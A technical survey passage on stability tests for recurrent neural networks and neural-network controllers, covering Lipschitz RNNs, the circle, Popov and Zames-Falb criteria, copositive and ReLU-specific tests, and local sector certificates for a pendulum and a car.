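where R is trainable, β lies between 0.5 and 1, and γ is positive. They call this the symmetric-skew decomposition. The parameter β sets the balance between the symmetric and the skew-symmetric part, and γ shifts all eigenvalues to the left.

The design addresses vanishing and exploding gradients. A recurrent network learns about an early input by passing gradients back through every later step, so the gradients vanish if the state decays quickly and explode if it grows. A linear system with a skew-symmetric matrix avoids both problems because it only rotates the state. But purely skew-symmetric weights have fewer than half the free parameters of a full matrix and cannot represent growth or decay, so Erichson and colleagues keep a small symmetric part.

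They bound the real parts of the eigenvalues of S by (1 − β) times the extreme eigenvalues of ½(R + Rᵀ), minus γ. The first term is too small by a factor of 2. For a single neuron with R = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0, the formula gives S = 1, but the printed bound gives 0.5. Removing the factor ½ corrects the bound.

When β is near 1, the decomposition causes problems for both conditions. W is then almost skew-symmetric, and (b) has no valid proof for asymmetric matrices. Aₛ is also close to −γI, so (a) requires σₘₐₓ(W) to be below roughly γ, which allows only very weak feedback unless γ is large.

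To classify handwritten digits pixel by pixel with 128 hidden units, Erichson and colleagues use β = 0.75 and γ = 0.001 for both matrices, and draw the initial entries of R at random on a scale of 0.1/128. If that scale is the standard deviation, the standard estimate for large random symmetric matrices puts the largest eigenvalue of Aₛ at about +0.005. The paper calls the scale a variance, which would raise the estimate to about +0.22. On either reading, Aₛ is not negative definite, and the network fails both of the theorem's conditions before training starts.

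The speech prediction network uses γ = 0.8 for A, β = 0.8 and 256 units. If the scale is again a standard deviation, Aₛ does start out negative definite, with all its eigenvalues at most −0.38. But W's largest singular value starts at 1.7 or more, so (a) still fails by a wide margin.

Training then moves the eigenvalues further. A lemma in the paper shows that one gradient step of size δ changes the eigenvalues of Aₛ and Wₛ by at most a constant times δ(1 − β)². One factor of 1 − β comes from how R enters the symmetric part, and the other from the gradient with respect to R. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore cuts the bound to a quarter, all else being equal. The constant is large because it contains e^((‖A‖ + ‖W‖)T), where T is the length of the sequence in units of time. A digit has 784 pixels and the step length is 0.03, so T is about 23.5. If both norms were 0.5, the exponential would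 be about 10¹⁰.

Erichson and colleagues also plot the largest real parts of the eigenvalues of A and W during training for several values of β. With larger β, the eigenvalues drift less and stay in the region of condition (b) "for more of the training time". Some networks therefore leave the region, and even those that stay have no certificate, because their W is asymmetric. Certifying a trained network requires testing its final weights, and the LMI is the natural tool for this.

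The lack of a certificate need not hurt accuracy on this task, because an eigenvalue of +0.005 in Aₛ lets the linear part grow by at most 13% over 23.5 units of time. A strong certificate could even reduce accuracy, because contraction shrinks the influence of early inputs as well as that of the initial state. At a rate of 0.38, the influence of the first pixel would fall to about 0.01% of its original size by the end of the sequence.

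### Results on sequence tasks

The main experiments in the paper use the MNIST digit dataset. The network reads the pixels one at a time, either in their natural order or in a fixed random order, and classifies the digit after the last one. The table gives test accuracies for networks trained with Euler steps and for some of the baselines that Erichson and colleagues list.

| Network | Hidden units | Ordered pixels | Permuted pixels |
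|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 128 | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| Antisymmetric RNN | 128 | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Exponential RNN | 360 | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Lipschitz RNN, best of ten runs | 128 | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Lipschitz RNN, average of ten runs | 128 | 99.2% | 95.9% |

The accuracies of 99.4% on ordered pixels and 96.3% on permuted pixels are the best of ten random initialisations. The network's average accuracy is also higher than the baselines' on ordered pixels, but on permuted pixels it is slightly below that of the exponential RNN, which has almost three times as many hidden units. The first version of the paper gave 99.0% for ordered pixels and up to 97.5% for permuted ones. Lim and colleagues later trained the network with ten seeds and also report an average of 99.2% on the ordered task.

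The advantage is larger on some other tasks. With about 200,000 parameters, the best Lipschitz RNN predicts frames of recorded speech with a mean squared error of 2.76, compared with 5.48 for the exponential RNN. On pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it reaches 64.2% accuracy with 256 units, compared with 58.7% for the antisymmetric RNN. When Erichson and colleagues vary β, accuracy is highest with β between 0.65 and 0.70 for ordered digits and between 0.8 and 0.85 for permuted ones. Accuracy also clearly depends on the linear term Ah. These ablations support the architecture and the parameterisation but do not test the stability theorem.

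Stability does not guarantee robustness to disturbed inputs. In the experiments of Lim and colleagues, white noise with a scale of 0.3 on the pixels cuts accuracy from 99.2% to 47.1% for the Lipschitz RNN and from 97.5% to 17.0% for the antisymmetric RNN. Adding noise to the hidden state during training raises the Lipschitz RNN's accuracy under this noise to 73.5%. A stability certificate bounds how the state responds to such noise, but it does not determine how far the state can move before the predicted digit changes.

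Accuracy on pixel-by-pixel MNIST is now so high that the task does little to distinguish models. At 99.4%, a network misclassifies 60 of the 10,000 test images, and several networks from 2020 and 2021 are within half a percentage point of that. Kozachkov and colleagues trained assemblies of small contracting networks on the same two tasks and on pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10, and reported the best results at the time among recurrent networks with a stability constraint.

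Gokhale and colleagues (2026) evaluate a network whose weights satisfy the sector LMI by construction and whose output is the equilibrium it settles to. It classifies 99.33% of MNIST images correctly with 89,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, it classifies 78.27% correctly, or 82.30% with augmented training data. These figures are not comparable with those of the Lipschitz RNN, because this network receives the whole image at once and does not need to retain information across a sequence.

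## When the circle criterion fails: choosing a less conservative test

When a loop fails the circle criterion, either some activation in the sector makes it unstable, or the test is too weak to prove that none does. To tell the two cases apart, one can multiply the output of every activation by a gain and compare the largest gain that the test certifies with the smallest gain known to cause instability. The gap between them measures how conservative the test is. If the two gains are equal, no other test can certify a larger gain for that class of activations.

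### What each test loses on the two-neuron network

In the two-neuron network, the weight w is the gain, and the true limit for the sector [0, 1] is w = 1. In earlier sections, the norm condition on the weights certified positive w up to 0.2, the norm-bound frequency test up to 0.48, and the circle criterion with Λ = I up to 0.56. With a free Λ, the circle criterion reaches the true limit.

The figure of 0.48 comes from the peak of the frequency response, which occurs at ω = 0, where G equals w times the matrix with rows (1, 1.6) and (0, 1). The singular values of that matrix have product 1, and their squares add up to 4.56, so they differ by √(4.56 − 2) = 1.6. The larger one is 0.8 + √1.64 ≈ 2.08, so the peak is about 2.08|w|, which is below 1 when |w| < 0.48.

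For positive weights in this network, most of the loss comes from weighting the two neurons equally, and the sign of the activation adds only 0.08. The sign matters far more for negative weights, because the norm-bound test certifies weights only down to −0.48, while the circle criterion has no lower limit.

### Monotone activations against merely non-expansive ones

Gokhale and colleagues work out how much the sign is worth for the firing-rate network h' = −h + σ(Wh + b). They compare non-expansive activations, whose slopes lie in [−1, 1], with activations that also never decrease, such as tanh and ReLU, whose slopes lie in [0, 1]. For slopes in [−1, 1], the network contracts at rate c if some positive definite P and positive diagonal Q satisfy

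[[−2(1 − c)P + WᵀQW, P], [P, −Q]] ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. For slopes in [0, 1] the condition is

[[−2(1 − c)P, P + WᵀQ], [P + QW, −2Q]] ⪯ 0.

The second matrix equals the first plus the matrix of the quadratic form −(Wh − u)ᵀQ(Wh − u), which is never positive. So every W that passes the first test passes the second with the same P, Q and c.

Take W = [[0, a], [−a, 0]], in which neuron 2 excites neuron 1 and neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2. With P = pI and Q = I, the second condition allows a positive rate when p² − 4p + a² < 0, which has a solution p exactly when |a| < 2. The first condition requires p² − 2p + a² < 0, which has a solution exactly when |a| < 1. No other choice of P and Q improves either limit. The table also includes the same network in discrete time, h_{k+1} = σ(Wh_k + b).

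| Network | Slopes in [−1, 1] | Slopes in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous time | \|a\| < 1 | \|a\| < 2 |
| Discrete time | \|a\| < 1 | \|a\| < 1 |

Monotonicity doesn't help the discrete-time network here, because σ(v) = v already gives it eigenvalues ±ia.

In continuous time with a constant input, the network settles for every a. The previous section proved this with a Lyapunov function made of integrals of the activations, for any invertible W whose symmetric part has eigenvalues below 1. For |a| ≥ 2, no purely quadratic function can serve as the Lyapunov function, so the next step is to add such integrals to the quadratic form.

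### Popov's criterion

For a single activation in the sector [0, 1] and a loop without feedthrough, Popov's criterion corresponds to the Lyapunov function

V = hᵀPh + 2η ∫₀^v σ(r) dr, with η ≥ 0.

The integral is never negative, since σ(r) has the same sign as r. Its term adds 2ηuv' to V'. On a sine wave of frequency ω, v' is iωv, so the KYP lemma now leads to the condition

Re[(1 + iωη)G(iω)] < 1

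at every ω and in the limit ω → ∞. The circle criterion is the case η = 0.

For the third-order plant G(s) = −k/(s + 1)³, the choice η = 1 cancels one of the three factors:

−Re[(1 + iω)G(iω)] = k Re 1/(1 + iω)² = k(1 − ω²)/(1 + ω²)².

The smallest value of the fraction is −1/8, at ω² = 3, so the Popov criterion certifies every positive k below 8, while the circle criterion certifies only k below 4. No η can certify k = 8 or above, because G(i√3) is the real number k/8, and multiplying it by 1 + iωη leaves its real part unchanged. At k = 8 the constant gain u = v puts two poles of the loop at ±i√3, so 8 is also the true stability limit.

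The Lyapunov function for this plant is simple enough to write out. Since h₃' = −h₃ + h₂, the sum v + v' is just h₂. Take

V = h₁²/(2k) + bh₂² + 2 ∫₀^{h₃} σ(r) dr.

Differentiating gives

V' = −2u(h₃ − u) − [h₁²/k + 2bh₂² + 2u² − 2bh₁h₂ + h₁u − 2h₂u].

The first term is zero or negative by the sector bound. The bracket is a quadratic form in h₁, h₂ and u with determinant (4b − 1)(2 − bk)/(2k), and it is positive definite exactly when 1/4 < b < 2/k. Such a b exists if and only if k < 8. For k = 6, b = 0.3 works. Adding a small term εh₃² to V makes it grow in the direction of h₃ as well, and the proof then gives exponential decay.

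The argument fails if the activation changes with time. The derivative of the integral then contains a further term, the integral of ∂σ/∂t, which can be positive. A loop with two stages shows the consequence:

h₁' = −h₁ − kσ(t, h₂), h₂' = −h₂ + h₁.

Here G(s) = −k/(s + 1)², and with η = 1 the Popov expression is −k/(1 + ω²), which is negative. So the criterion certifies every positive k when σ doesn't depend on t. Now let the activation be a gain that is 0 while |h₂| grows and 1 while |h₂| shrinks. Starting from (1, 0), the state reaches (1/e, 1/e) after one unit of time. The gain then switches on, and when h₂ returns to zero the size of h₁ is

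√(1 + k) · exp(−1 − (π − arctan √k)/√k).

For k = 25 this factor is 1.32, so the state grows by 32% every 1.35 units of time, even though the loop is stable with either gain alone.

The test still applies to networks with biases, because shifting the equilibrium to zero keeps each activation function time-invariant. With several neurons, each has its own integral and η, which adds one unknown per neuron to the LMI.

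### Zames-Falb multipliers

Popov's criterion uses only the sector bound on σ. If the slopes of σ also lie in [0, 1], one can compare its values at two different times. R. O'Shea proposed the resulting test in the 1960s, and G. Zames and P. Falb made it rigorous in 1968.

Let y = v − u. When the slopes lie in [0, 1], u never decreases as y increases, so u is the slope of a convex function F of y. A convex function lies above its tangents, and hence

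F(y(t − τ)) − F(y(t)) ≥ u(t)[y(t − τ) − y(t)]

for every delay τ. Integrate over all time, for signals that die away. The two terms on the left cancel, which leaves

∫ u(t)y(t) dt ≥ ∫ u(t)y(t − τ) dt.

A delayed copy of y never matches u better than y itself does. Averaging over delays with weights h(τ) ≥ 0 of total at most 1 gives an inequality for a filtered signal. Its multiplier is M(iω) = 1 − H(iω), where H is the Fourier transform of the weights, and the stability condition becomes

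Re[M(iω)(1 − G(iω))] ≥ ε > 0 at every ω.

With no weights, M = 1 and this is the circle criterion. Otherwise M rotates 1 − G(iω) by less than 90 degrees in either direction, so it can make the real part positive at frequencies where it was negative. It cannot do this where 1 − G(iω) is a negative real number. At such a frequency G(iω) is real and above 1, so some constant gain between 0 and 1 makes the loop oscillate.

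The weights may be negative if the activation is odd, meaning σ(−v) = −σ(v), provided their absolute values add up to less than 1. The function tanh is odd, but it stops being odd when shifted to a nonzero equilibrium, so a network with biases needs nonnegative weights.

Passing this test guarantees less than passing the circle criterion. Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025), in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, explain that the multipliers do not bound how far apart two different inputs can drive the loop. They prove that the loop responds weakly to weak noise when the other inputs settle to constants, provided the stability proof does not rely on the nonlinearity being odd. But under a periodic input, the response may have a longer period than the input or even be chaotic. A smaller family of multipliers, due to D. Altshuller, guarantees a unique attracting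 response with the same period as the input. However, Heath and colleagues show that suitable multipliers of this family exist for every period only if the loop also passes the circle criterion. The circle criterion therefore remains the right test for a recurrent network with a varying input.

### A test that goes beyond Zames-Falb

Zames-Falb multipliers were the strongest known test for slope-restricted activations for so long that J. Carrasco conjectured that they were exact. Kharitenko and Scherer (2022) proved a discrete-time version of this conjecture in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*. If no multiplier works for G, then for some number d, d identical copies of G can be connected through an activation on d-dimensional vectors so that the response to disturbances exceeds any given bound. This activation is the gradient of a convex function, but it may couple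 the copies, so the theorem does not settle whether the multipliers are exact for ordinary scalar activations.

Kharitenko settled the question in July 2026 by refuting the conjecture. His example is

G(z) = (1.1z + 0.6)/(z² + 1.8z + 0.9),

with an activation whose slopes lie in [0, κ]. The largest real part of G on the unit circle is about 4.55, so the circle criterion certifies κ only up to 0.22. Zames-Falb multipliers reach 1.84. A new test certifies 2.1466, and a known instability criterion shows that the loop fails from 2.1471.

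The new test starts from the same fact as Zames-Falb, that u rises with y, where now y = v − u/κ. If we take N successive samples of the pair (y, u), add the pair (0, 0) and sort by y, the values of u are also in order. The 2N gaps between neighbouring values are therefore nonnegative, and each sample is plus or minus a sum of gaps. Any quadratic expression in the samples can then be rewritten in terms of the gaps, with one matrix for each possible ordering. The expression is nonnegative for every monotone activation exactly when all these matrices are copositive, where a matrix S is copositive if xᵀSx ≥ 0 for every vector x without negative entries. This condition is weaker than positive semidefiniteness. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is copositive, since 2x₁x₂ ≥ 0 for such vectors, but it has the eigenvalue −1.

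One inequality that this method admits and Zames-Falb multipliers miss, even with the help of arbitrary squares, needs only two samples:

y₁² + y₂² + u₁² + u₂² + 1.5(y₁u₁ + y₂u₂) + 2y₂u₁ − 4y₁u₂ ≥ 0.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found this example, and the proof that it holds takes half a page.

There are (N + 1)! orderings, and deciding whether a matrix is copositive is intractable in general. Kharitenko replaces copositivity with a sufficient condition that a solver can check, which is that the matrix is the sum of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a matrix with no negative entries. The table gives the largest certified κ.

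| Samples N | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zames-Falb | 0.2845 | 0.8035 | 1.7046 | 1.7336 | 1.8315 |
| Copositive test | 0.3317 | 1.2304 | 2.0784 | 2.1466 | 2.1466 |
| Orderings | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |

Four samples are enough to beat every Zames-Falb multiplier, and with four samples the exact certificate described earlier proves stability at κ = 2. The gap between the values proved stable and those known to be unstable is now 0.0005. But this loop has only one activation, and with hundreds there are too many orderings for the method to be usable.

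### Why checking every constant gain is not enough

Replacing the activation with a constant gain κ and checking the poles of the loop for every κ in the allowed range does not prove that the loop is stable with the original activation. The first section mentions counterexamples for both sector-bounded activations (Aizerman's conjecture) and slope-restricted activations (Kalman's conjecture).

Kharitenko's example is a counterexample to the discrete-time form of Kalman's. With u = κv, the poles are the roots of

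z² + (1.8 − 1.1κ)z + 0.9 − 0.6κ.

The closed-loop poles stay inside the unit circle until one reaches z = 1, which happens when 3.7 = 1.7κ, so every constant gain up to 2.176 gives a stable loop. But from κ = 2.1471 on, some activation with slopes in [0, κ] makes the loop unstable. A constant gain responds to a sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency. A curved activation also produces multiples of that frequency, and the combined signal can sustain itself around the loop even when no single sine wave can.

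Testing constant gains is still a quick way to find failures, but in a network the gains must be allowed to differ between neurons. In the three-neuron counterexample of the previous section, the loop is unstable when neuron 1 has gain 1 and the other two have gain 0, but stable when all three have gain 1.

### For which activations the circle criterion is exact

Whether a failed circle test implies instability depends on the class of feedback elements.

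For activations that don't change with time, it does not, as the third-order plant shows.

The circle criterion is again not necessary for stability when activations may change with time but have no memory, even though this class is much larger. Kharitenko cites a 1993 paper by Megretski for the claim that the criterion is necessary for static, time-varying sector-bounded nonlinearities. If "static" means without memory, that claim is too strong, and the two-stage loop above is a counterexample. The real part of −k/(1 + iω)² is at most k/8, so the circle criterion certifies k < 8. The switching rule used above is the worst possible, because at each state it selects the gain that pushes the trajectory furthest outwards. Its growth factor per half-turn is below 1 for every k up to about 16.8. Any other activation in the sector keeps the state inside the curve that this worst trajectory traces,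 so the loop is stable for all of them when k is below about 16.8, more than twice the certified range.

The circle criterion is exact for the class of feedback elements with memory that Guiver and Logemann consider. With one activation, a quadratic function V = hᵀPh that decreases strictly for every activation in the sector exists if and only if the criterion holds. In the two-stage loop, any common Lyapunov function for k between 8 and 16.8 therefore cannot be quadratic.

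### Tests for ReLU alone

A ReLU has properties that other activations in the sector lack. Its output u is never negative, it is never below the input v, and u(v − u) is exactly zero. Richardson, Turner and Gunn, in *Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems*, multiply these facts together across neurons. Since uᵢ ≥ 0 and uⱼ − vⱼ ≥ 0,

uᵢ(uⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0 and uᵢuⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair of neurons.

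In the LMI, the diagonal Λ then becomes a full matrix whose off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and whose diagonal entries may have either sign. The LMI also gains a second matrix, which has no negative entries. The Popov version also adds integrals to V, which for ReLU are squares, giving V = hᵀPh + Σ λᵢuᵢ² with every λᵢ positive.

They compare the largest certified gain on eight systems from the literature. Four of them show the range of outcomes.

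| States, ReLUs | Circle | Popov | Zames-Falb | Circle for ReLU | Popov for ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3 | 20.9 | 434 | 436 | 39.5 | 9,990 |
| 6, 4 | 0.0813 | 0.0824 | 0.0845 | 0.0814 | 0.0830 |
| 6, 4 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.279 | 0.390 | 0.505 |
| 8, 4 | 0.0966 | 0.0968 | 0.1040 | 0.1232 | 0.1462 |

The ReLU version of Popov's criterion does at least as well as every older test on seven of the eight systems. The exception is the system in the second row, where Zames-Falb multipliers are slightly better.

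With a single ReLU there are no pairs of neurons to exploit. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, create pairs by treating N successive time steps as one large step, so that one ReLU at N different times acts as a bank of N ReLUs. Their example, converted to positive feedback, is

G(z) = −α(2z + 0.92)/(z² − 0.5z).

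For slopes in [0, 1], the circle criterion certifies stability up to α = 0.651. Zames-Falb multipliers raise this limit to 1.087, the value at which the constant gain u = v makes the loop unstable. The ReLU test reaches 0.652 for one step, 4.3 for five, 33.5 for eight and 181.5 for twelve, and each search takes about five seconds.

The true limit for ReLU is infinite, which a short calculation confirms. The loop obeys

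v_{k+2} = 0.5v_{k+1} − α(2u_{k+1} + 0.92u_k).

If α > 1/4 and v_{k+1} is positive, then v_{k+2} is negative, the ReLU switches off, and v stays negative and halves at every later step. For smaller α the circle criterion applies. So the loop settles for every α ≥ 0, and even the value of 181.5 is conservative. The instability at 1.087 requires the gain to act on negative v too, but a ReLU outputs zero there.

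*Strengthened stability analysis of discrete-time Lurie systems involving ReLU neural networks* (Richardson, Turner and colleagues, 2024) lists the constant-gain limit next to its results as an upper bound on what any test can certify. The bound applies to tests that must hold for every nonlinearity in the sector, but not to tests specific to ReLU.

The same paper proves that if the origin is the only equilibrium of a ReLU loop without biases and attracts every state in some ball around it, then it attracts every state. This is because multiplying the initial state by a positive number multiplies the whole trajectory by that number. When a global test fails on such a loop, searching for a smaller region of attraction is therefore pointless. The origin is the only equilibrium if A − I + BU(I − DU)⁻¹C is invertible for each of the 2^m diagonal matrices U with entries 0 and 1, where m is the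 number of ReLUs.

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) characterizes all the quadratic inequalities that repeated ReLU satisfies. Once the signs of the m inputs are fixed, both the input v and the output u are linear in the absolute values |vᵢ|. A quadratic inequality therefore holds for ReLU exactly when 2^m matrices, one per sign pattern, are all copositive. Only ReLU and its mirror image −max(0, −v) satisfy the complete set, and no quadratic inequality can separate the two. In an example with four ReLUs, the complete set proves stability up to a gain of about 1.10, compared with 0.70 for the previously known inequalities combined. The computing times are similar in that example, but 20 neurons would require more than a million matrix conditions.

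All of these tests require each activation to remain a ReLU when the equilibrium is shifted to the origin, and biases usually prevent that. If a neuron's input at equilibrium is −1, its shifted activation is max(0, ṽ − 1), which is below ṽ at ṽ = 0.5, so the inequality u ≥ v fails. If the input at equilibrium is 1, the shifted activation is max(−1, ṽ), which can be negative, so u ≥ 0 fails. Richardson and colleagues leave biases to future work.

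For the difference between two trajectories, Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove an inequality that couples two neurons and needs only slopes in [0, 1]:

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δu₁Δu₂ ≥ 0.

If Δv₁ and Δv₂ have the same sign, so do the output changes Δu₁ and Δu₂. If they have opposite signs, Δu₁Δu₂ is at least Δv₁Δv₂, and the left side is at least Δv₁² + Δv₂². This inequality is a valid replacement for the coupled one that an earlier section refuted, but in the small test network it did not tighten the bound on the slope from input to output, which stayed at 1.253. The complete set for differences, which requires 4^m conditions, lowered the bound to 1.182, and random sampling of input pairs gave a lower bound of the same value.

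### Which test to try next

The choice of test depends first on the input to the loop. If the input varies and the certificate has to cover that variation, only tests that compare trajectories are suitable. If the input is constant, the sector LMI with a free Λ is the natural first test, and Popov's criterion is the extension that adds the least computation. If both fail, trying a few random sets of constant gains may show that the loop is unstable for some activation in the class. Zames-Falb multipliers or ReLU inequalities are worth the extra computation only after this check.

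The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of neurons. For a controller with 200 ReLUs and a plant with 4 states, the sector LMI has 210 unknowns. The ReLU version of the circle criterion has about 80,000, because it includes two full 200 × 200 matrices. Richardson and colleagues tested it on systems with at most five ReLUs.

The last column of the table gives the number of unknowns for 9 states and 3 activations where Richardson and colleagues report it, and otherwise the number of matrix conditions.

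| Test | Activations it covers | Compares trajectories under a varying input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm condition on the weights | slopes in [−1, 1], may change with time | yes | two eigenvalue or singular value calculations |
| Norm-bound frequency test | slopes in [−1, 1], may change with time | yes | one Hamiltonian eigenvalue calculation |
| Circle criterion, free Λ | sector [0, 1], may change with time | yes, if the slopes also lie in [0, 1] | 48 unknowns |
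| Popov | sector [0, 1], fixed in time, no feedthrough | no | 51 unknowns |
| Zames-Falb | slopes in [0, 1], fixed in time | no | 252 unknowns |
| Copositive test on N samples | one activation, slopes in [0, κ], fixed in time, discrete time | no | (N + 1)! matrix conditions |
| Circle for ReLU | ReLU, no shift from biases | no | 63 unknowns |
| Popov for ReLU | ReLU, no shift from biases, no feedthrough | no | 66 unknowns |
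| Complete ReLU set | ReLU, no shift from biases | only in its version for differences | 2^m matrix conditions, or 4^m for differences |

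## Certifying a plant controlled by a feedforward network

The sector [0, 1] includes the zero activation, so it cannot certify a controller that has to stabilise an unstable plant. For |v| ≤ δ, however, the ratio tanh(v)/v is at least tanh(δ)/δ, so tanh lies in the narrower sector [tanh(δ)/δ, 1], which excludes the zero activation. A certificate built on this local sector covers only starting states from which v stays within ±δ. The states it covers are part of the equilibrium's region of attraction, which is the set of all states from which the loop converges to that equilibrium.

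### The procedure

Yin and colleagues certify the stability of a discrete-time plant h_{k+1} = Aₚh_k + Bₚq_k whose input q = π(h) comes from a feedforward network. They first find an equilibrium h* = Aₚh* + Bₚπ(h*) and run it through the network to get the input v* of every neuron.

Next, one assumes that each neuron in the first layer has an input within δ of its equilibrium value. This limits the outputs of the first layer, and therefore the inputs of the second. If a neuron has weights yⱼ and its inputs lie within rⱼ of cⱼ, their weighted sum lies within Σ|yⱼ|rⱼ of Σyⱼcⱼ. For example, two tanh neurons with inputs within ±0.5 have outputs within ±0.462. A second-layer neuron with weights 1 and −2 then has an input within ±1.39, where tanh has the local sector [0.64, 1]. This bound allows the two outputs to vary independently. If the first-layer neurons always had equal inputs, the second-layer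 input would stay within ±0.462.

The third step is to compute a local sector around each v*. For tanh with v* = 1 and inputs between 0 and 2, the chords through v* have slopes between 0.20 and 0.76, while the global bound is 0 to 1.

Finally, a solver looks for a positive definite P and a positive diagonal Λ such that, for all deviations (h, u) ≠ 0 from the equilibrium,

(Aₚh + Bu)ᵀP(Aₚh + Bu) − hᵀPh + 2(u − K₁v)ᵀΛ(K₂v − u) < 0.

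Here B, C and D come from stacking the layers, v = Ch + Du, and the diagonal matrices K₁ and K₂ contain the lower and upper local slopes. A second set of inequalities, one for each row wᵢ of the first weight matrix, requires

wᵢP⁻¹wᵢᵀ ≤ δ².

The largest value of |wᵢh| on the ellipsoid hᵀPh ≤ 1 is √(wᵢP⁻¹wᵢᵀ), so these inequalities keep the ellipsoid inside the region where the local sectors hold. If the state is in the ellipsoid, the sectors hold, so V = hᵀPh falls and the next state is in the ellipsoid too. By induction, the sectors hold at every step and the state converges. To make the ellipsoid large, Yin and colleagues minimise the trace of P.

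### Why the ellipsoid must fit inside the assumed region

A small example shows what goes wrong without the second set of inequalities. Let

h₁⁺ = 1.1h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 tanh(h₁), h₂⁺ = 0.5h₂,

where the plus sign marks the next time step. The controller reads only h₁, so v = h₁. Without the controller h₁ grows by 10% per step. With it, an activation gain of κ = tanh(v)/v multiplies h₁ by 1.1 − 0.5κ, which is below 1 when κ > 0.2. That is true for |v| < 5.0.

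At the initial state (0, 3), the activation input is zero, well inside this range. But h₂ pushes h₁ to 3.0, 4.3, 4.98 and 5.4 on successive steps, and h₁ then grows without limit. So the strip |h₁| < 5 does not lie entirely within the region of attraction, although the controller is strong enough everywhere in the strip.

If P is diagonal, the LMI can be solved by hand. The certified ellipse can then come arbitrarily close to one with half-width δ along h₁ and δ√(0.75(1 − m²)) along h₂, where m = 1.1 − 0.5 tanh(δ)/δ.

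| Assumed bound δ | Lower slope | Half-width along h₁ | Half-width along h₂ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 2 | 0.89 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.93 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.77 | 9.7 |
| 4.9 | 0.20 | 4.9 | 0.27 | 4.2 |

A larger δ leaves more room for the ellipse but loosens the sector, so the ellipse's area rises and then falls as δ increases. Yin and colleagues recommend trying a grid of values for δ and keeping the best. Even the best result is conservative here. Along the h₂ axis, the loop converges from starting values up to about 2.7, almost three times the largest certified value.

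### A pendulum and a car

The first example in their paper is an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. The controller is a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning without biases so that the upright position is an equilibrium. The motor torque saturates at 0.7 N·m. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 0.74 N·m, so no controller can push the pendulum straight back up from rest at more than about 72 degrees from upright.

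The analysis handles the plant's nonlinearity in the same way as the network's. It writes sin θ as θ minus the remainder θ − sin θ, which lies in the sector [0, 0.087] for |θ| ≤ 0.73 rad (42 degrees). It also uses a local sector for the saturation. With δ = 0.1 the solver finds an ellipse, which Yin and colleagues plot without stating its size. At that δ the first layer is almost linear, since tanh(0.1)/0.1 is 0.997.

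The second example steers a car at 28 m/s. The four states are the car's distance from the lane edge, its heading error and the rates of change of both. The network again has 2 × 32 tanh neurons, and the steering angle saturates at 30 degrees. Training used curved roads, but the certificate is for a straight one.

For the car, the paper compares two descriptions of the activations. The first uses only local sectors, and the second adds a Zames-Falb constraint that links each neuron's values at successive time steps. The added constraint raises the largest usable δ from 0.67 to 1.4 and, at δ = 0.6, raises det(P⁻¹) from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The paper calls this determinant proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid, but the volume grows with its square root, so the certified region is about 1.9 times as large, not 3.4. The constraint also adds one state per neuron, so P grows from a 4 ×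 4 matrix with 10 unknowns to a 68 × 68 matrix with 2,346.

### Unknown dynamics and disk margins

The car example also allows for an imperfect actuator. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) describes an unknown part of the loop by a quadratic inequality on its signals, summed over time. If the unknown part is a stable linear system that amplifies signals by at most 0.1, its input p and output w satisfy

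Σ (0.01p² − w²) ≥ 0

over any number of steps from a zero initial condition. The LMI gains this expression with a positive multiplier. Because the inequality holds only for the sum, V may rise at a single step, but it never exceeds its initial value, so the state stays in the ellipsoid.

Yin and colleagues add such a w to the steering command and obtain the regions above for every unknown system of that size. Control engineers call this a disk margin, the size of a disc of complex numbers f, containing 1, such that the loop stays stable when f multiplies the plant input. Real values of f change the gain, and the other values also shift the phase. A radius of 0.1 around 1 allows gains from 0.9 to 1.1, or a phase shift of up to 5.7 degrees at unchanged gain. Yin and colleagues assume this radius and do not search for the largest one. Engineers usually want a phase margin of 30 degrees or more,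 so 5.7 degrees is a modest guarantee. It does not cover a pure time delay, because the delay's phase shift exceeds 5.7 degrees at high frequencies.

Enlarging the region reduces the tolerance to gain errors. In the two-state example above, the controller still holds h₁ if its output weakens to a fraction f with fκ > 0.2. This fraction can be as low as 0.42 for δ = 2, but must stay above 0.80 for δ = 4.

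### Intervals for the plant's matrices

An engineer may know the form of the plant but not its exact coefficients. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) lets each entry of Aₚ and Bₚ lie anywhere in a given interval. It also requires π(0) = 0, because a nonzero equilibrium would move with the plant's coefficients.

The LMI above is quadratic in the plant matrices, but a Schur complement makes it linear. It then holds for all matrices in the intervals if it holds at the corners, where every entry takes its lowest or highest value. With n states and m inputs there can be 2^(n(n+m)) corners. Zhang and Xu avoid checking every corner by bounding the effect of the uncertainty with a few additional unknowns. They derive three such relaxed tests and prove that all three certify the same loops, so one can use the test that takes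 the least computation.

Their first example uses the same controller on a linearised pendulum with a tenth of the friction and a length known to within 0.01 m. The relaxed tests certify an ellipse of area 1.560, compared with 1.561 for the corner test. Because the model replaces sin θ by θ, the certificate does not apply to the real pendulum unless the analysis includes a term for the difference.

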